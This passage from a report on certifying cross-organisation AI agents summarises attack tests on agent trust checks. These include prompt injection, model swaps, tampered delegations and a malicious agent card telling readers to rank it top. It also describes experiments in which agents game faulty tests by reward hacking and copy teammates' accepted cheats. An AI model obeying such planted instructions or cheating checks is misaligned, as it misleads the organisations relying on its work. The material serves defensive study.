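Cutting the price of audits is riskier. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price below the cost of honest work, and many auditors filed false reports. BBBOnLine's checks were slower, and few sites ever got through them. A shared fund that pays for proper audits of small firms would avoid both problems, but large firms may see little reason to pay for their competitors' certificates.

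Certifiers are also harder to discipline when a few of them dominate the market. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar because it was small. A few months earlier, an intruder had attacked Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market for website certificates. ENISA observed that withdrawing trust from a certifier of that size would have had serious consequences worldwide, and that such certifiers are arguably too large to fail.

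## How many attacks do the checks stop, and what do they miss?

Nobody yet has the incident records to show whether certified agents cause less harm, but several research teams have tested the checks by attacking them. Nguyen and Husain ran the broadest of these tests on their own design, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI). With every check switched on, the system stopped an average of 84% of attacks, up from 43% with none. The checks stopped nearly all attacks that used forged identities or altered configurations, but did little to stop attacks that misled approved agents.

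### The Agent Trust Infrastructure test

The test took place in a simulation of eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and the same five agents. Four agents ran university offices, such as admissions and financial aid, and the fifth was a liaison, the only one that could contact other organisations. ATI checks requests in five layers:

- **Identity:** the request carries a valid signature from the agent's key.
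- **Trust:** a recognised authority vouches for that key, the certificate is current, and nobody has revoked the partner organisation.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, search tool and system prompt match the approved versions.
- **Policy:** each database read or write obeys three rules. Other organisations may not cause writes, nobody may process a transaction twice, and the financial aid office releases only one record at a time.
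- **Accountability:** a log records each allowed action. This layer blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 types of attack. They wrote five wordings of each type and ran every wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per type. They started without any checks and then added one layer at a time. Five judge models read each transcript and decided by majority whether the system had stopped the attack.

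| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks | Layer responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| An impostor uses a certificate from an unknown authority | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| An agent presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| An authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
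| A compromised partner sends material with a hidden payload | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone resubmits a processed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
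| A staff member asks for a bulk export | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Someone tells an agent to extract another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
| Notes that the agent reads contain a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% | None |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |

The overall rate rose from 43% to 49% with identity checks, 61% with trust, 76% with attestation and 84% with policy. For three attack types (the expired certificate, the wrong authority and the rewritten prompt), Nguyen and Husain ran only the trials without checks and those with the decisive layer, and inferred the other figures. For the 11 types they measured throughout, the rate rose from 40% to 80%.

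Without checks, an attack failed only when the model happened to refuse. Refusal doesn't protect against a swapped model, because the replacement does the job and its behaviour doesn't reveal the change. The policy rules stopped only some attacks because they apply to specific actions. For example, the rule against repeated transactions relies on a transaction number, which some models left out.

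The last attack, which the paper calls collusion, looks exactly like a legitimate task that involves two offices. A rule against it would also block honest work, so ATI flags such requests for review. In rows without an effective check, Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so the apparent gain against data extraction and the apparent loss against bulk exports mean little.

The checks did not disrupt ordinary work. Agents completed 82 of 90 normal tasks without ATI and 83 of 90 with it. Excluding network delays, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, or 0.02% of a one-second model call.

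### How far the 84% carries over

The 84% is an unweighted average over 14 attack types, so a different list would give a different figure. For the attacks in the last four rows of the table, the average rose only from about 56% to 58%. An attacker who knows which checks a supplier uses will choose one of these attacks, so the supplier should not expect to stop 84% of real attacks. The 100% figure for a compromised partner assumes that someone has already discovered the compromise and revoked the partner.

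All eight organisations ran inside one process. The same program created and checked the signatures, which never crossed a network. Each organisation checked only its own agents' configurations, using direct comparisons inside that program rather than signed reports. The jump from 0% to 100% for swapped models therefore shows only that software can spot a mismatch when it can see the agent's real settings, not that a cloud supplier could tell if a customer had changed the model behind its renewal agent. The tool check compared only the names of the tool's module and function, so an edited tool that kept both names might have passed.

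Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that does let the receiving organisation check the caller, but none of the results come from it. The calling company's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. However, the calling company's own server writes the report, so a dishonest company, or an intruder who controls the server, could report the approved configuration while running another. Hardware reports would make this harder, but the package does not include them.

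The attacked models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old and mostly small. Newer ones would probably refuse more attacks without the checks, which would shrink the gain from the checks in several rows, though not for a silent model swap. Some early trials may also have counted empty replies from an overloaded model service as results.

Four of the five judge models were also among the models under attack, so some graded their own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, but that is only mildly reassuring if they make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, cites evidence that judge models favour models that resemble them.

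### Other attack tests from 2026

Few studies have tested defences so far. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, identified 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tried 15 attacks on a delegation chain in which a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent handled a medical claim. The checks rejected 14 of them, including repeated requests and altered amounts. The other attack added the power to approve reimbursements to the hospital's permissions. It passed because the software checked the order of the participants but not whether each grant was narrower than the one before.

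In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent, a legitimate participant, raised the claim limit from €120 to €9,000 and still passed all the insurer's checks. This result is more worrying for dealings between organisations. The participants protected the authorisation with one shared secret key, so any of them could rewrite it and produce a valid code for the new version. The insurer could have detected the change if the original authorisation had been signed with a private key that the hospital did not hold. The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, again excluding network delays.

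*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in the A2A protocol. The caller's identity can get lost as a task passes through several agents, which lets attackers collect credentials. The paper also showed how a rogue agent could obtain data by advertising unverified abilities.

#### Agent cards that try to influence the reader

An authentic agent card can still contain text meant to manipulate the agent that reads it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid A2A cards. Two reviewers classed 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools. The reviewers judged only the text of the cards, so some of the other 282 may belong to agents that behave badly.

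The researchers then asked nine models to find the 28 bad cards. GPT-5.5 found 25 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 found all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would turn away nearly half of all honest agents. On 260 malicious cards the researchers generated for the test, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across the models, so a supplier that relies on a model to screen cards needs to test that model.

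#### When a verified name lends weight to bad advice

Proof of identity can even increase harm if a language model decides what to do with it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a coordinating agent that assigned work to four helper agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The coordinator was the model Minimax-M3, tested in three software environments. When the system attested that the helpers' displayed identities were genuine, the harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one environment and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, but barely changed in the third, from 16.7 to 16.9.

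Mao and colleagues argue that a verified name makes a risky helper more credible. Hiding the names helped the coordinator notice risks, but the harm score rose slightly in two of the three environments. Labels were only part of the problem. Across all 16 combinations of model and environment, the coordinator acted on the risky advice in an average of 72% of cases, even though another helper had contradicted it.

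These helpers all worked for one user, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents from separate organisations. But the supplier can avoid the same mistake by having ordinary software look up permissions for the verified identity and having its agent judge each request on its content.

### Approved agents that go wrong

A configuration check compares an agent's parts with an approved list. It does not cover the text the agent reads, the answers it gives, or changes that leave the names of its parts the same.

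#### Hidden instructions

The 52% for hidden instructions in the ATI test is an average over five models with very different results. Two stopped none of these attacks, while another stopped 93%. Newer models do much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers often cannot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

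How often an attack succeeds depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A configuration check therefore gives the supplier some indirect evidence about the renewal agent's behaviour. If the supplier knows the agent's model, tools and safeguards, it can look up how well that combination resists hidden instructions. It still cannot tell whether the web page the agent read this morning contained hidden instructions that the agent followed.

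#### Confident mistakes

Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and often misstate how confident they are. The renewal agent might misread a message about three terabytes, order three years of storage, and describe the order as what the employee requested. The agent's configuration would still match and its signature would still be valid. The supplier can catch such an error only if the order conflicts with the delegation's limits or the supplier's own records, or if someone at the company checks the terms.

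One successful test is also weak evidence about the next order because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

#### A familiar name with a different model behind it

A check that compares only the model's name will miss any update the host makes under that name. One name can also cover two models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded Claude Fable 5 falling back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. A purchasing agent would probably trigger fewer fallbacks, but a supplier that approves "Claude Fable 5" is in effect approving both models and the rule for choosing between them.

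An update or a fallback doesn't necessarily make the agent worse, but either can make earlier test results out of date. The company could promise to report the updates it knows about, and the supplier could periodically repeat a few test orders to catch the rest.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's conduct also depends on the other agents whose work it sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke this rule, for example by writing code to return the wrong answer the test expected.

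When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule stayed the same, so a configuration check would give the same result in both cases.

Some of the cheating came from the instructions. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence in the instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. A hash of the instructions would reveal that someone had added the sentence, but not that it would encourage cheating.

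#### Rejecting a cheat did not contain it

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The file may have encouraged cheating both by suggesting that the group tolerated it and by showing agents how to do it. A rejection removes the suggestion of tolerance but leaves the working code visible. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

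Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Over three further rounds, the overall share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, but cheating did carry over in a smaller experiment, where agents started a second problem in the same conversation with an empty file. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose file had been empty from the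 start.

Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model in the study and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts in real use.

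None of the experiments involved separate organisations, but a similar problem could arise if several companies' agents shared a workspace. Suppose a procurement firm's agent splits a $15,000 order in two to stay under a $10,000 approval limit, and the supplier's system accepts both halves. The renewal agent could read this in the shared order history and split its own orders, even though nobody had changed its configuration. The supplier could ask which shared records an agent reads and check for split orders before marking an order as accepted.

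### When many agents share the same weakness

Suppose a supplier has forty customers, and each customer's agent passes a test showing that only 2% of hidden instructions would mislead it. If the agents fail independently, an attack misleads 0.8 of them on average, and an attack that misleads ten or more is practically impossible. If all forty run the same model in the same way, they may all fail on the same instructions. If they do, the average is still 0.8, but 2% of attacks mislead all forty. A supplier that tests each agent separately would measure the same 2% failure rate in both cases.

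The correlation between agents' errors, *ρ*, measures how far they fail together. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When *N* equally reliable agents make the same judgement, their average is only as good as the average of a smaller number of independent agents:

*N*ₑ = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured these correlations on forecasting questions. The average correlation between two agents was 0.68 if they used the same model, which makes ten such agents worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. It was 0.40 if they used different models, which makes ten worth about 2.2. A market of ten honest agents using the same model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

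A supplier that asks three agents to approve a large order may therefore get little more protection than it would from one. Buying the agents from several AI companies helps only somewhat. In the prompt-injection contest, 44–81% of attacks that had worked on the most resistant models also worked on others.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared how seven models traded in 64 invented market situations. They looked for similarities that remained in the models' decisions after accounting for the gap between the asset's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike, but models from the same provider were not significantly more alike than models from different providers.

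In a simulation of a whole market with accurate information, prices moved closer to true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Nobody had tampered with any of the agents, so a check of each one's identity and configuration would have found nothing wrong.

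#### What limited disclosure could reveal

An assessor or marketplace could look for shared weaknesses without publishing any company's configuration. Each company would confidentially report its agent's base model and version, and the assessor or marketplace would publish only totals, such as "28 of 40 agents use the same base model". Companies would have to name the base model because a product name can hide it, as with Cursor's Composer 2.

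Counting names would miss models that fail in the same way for other reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and argues that audits should compare the models' behaviour. The assessor could give every agent the same 200 secret questions and publish only how much their failures overlap. If two agents each failed 20 questions independently, they would share about two failures. If they shared 15, using both would add little protection. Some overlap is normal because some questions are hard for every model, so the assessor should also report the typical overlap between unrelated agents.

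The assessor could also use the confidential list of base models after an incident. If a hidden instruction misled one customer's agent, the assessor could warn the other companies using the same base model and ask them to test for it, without telling the supplier who they were.
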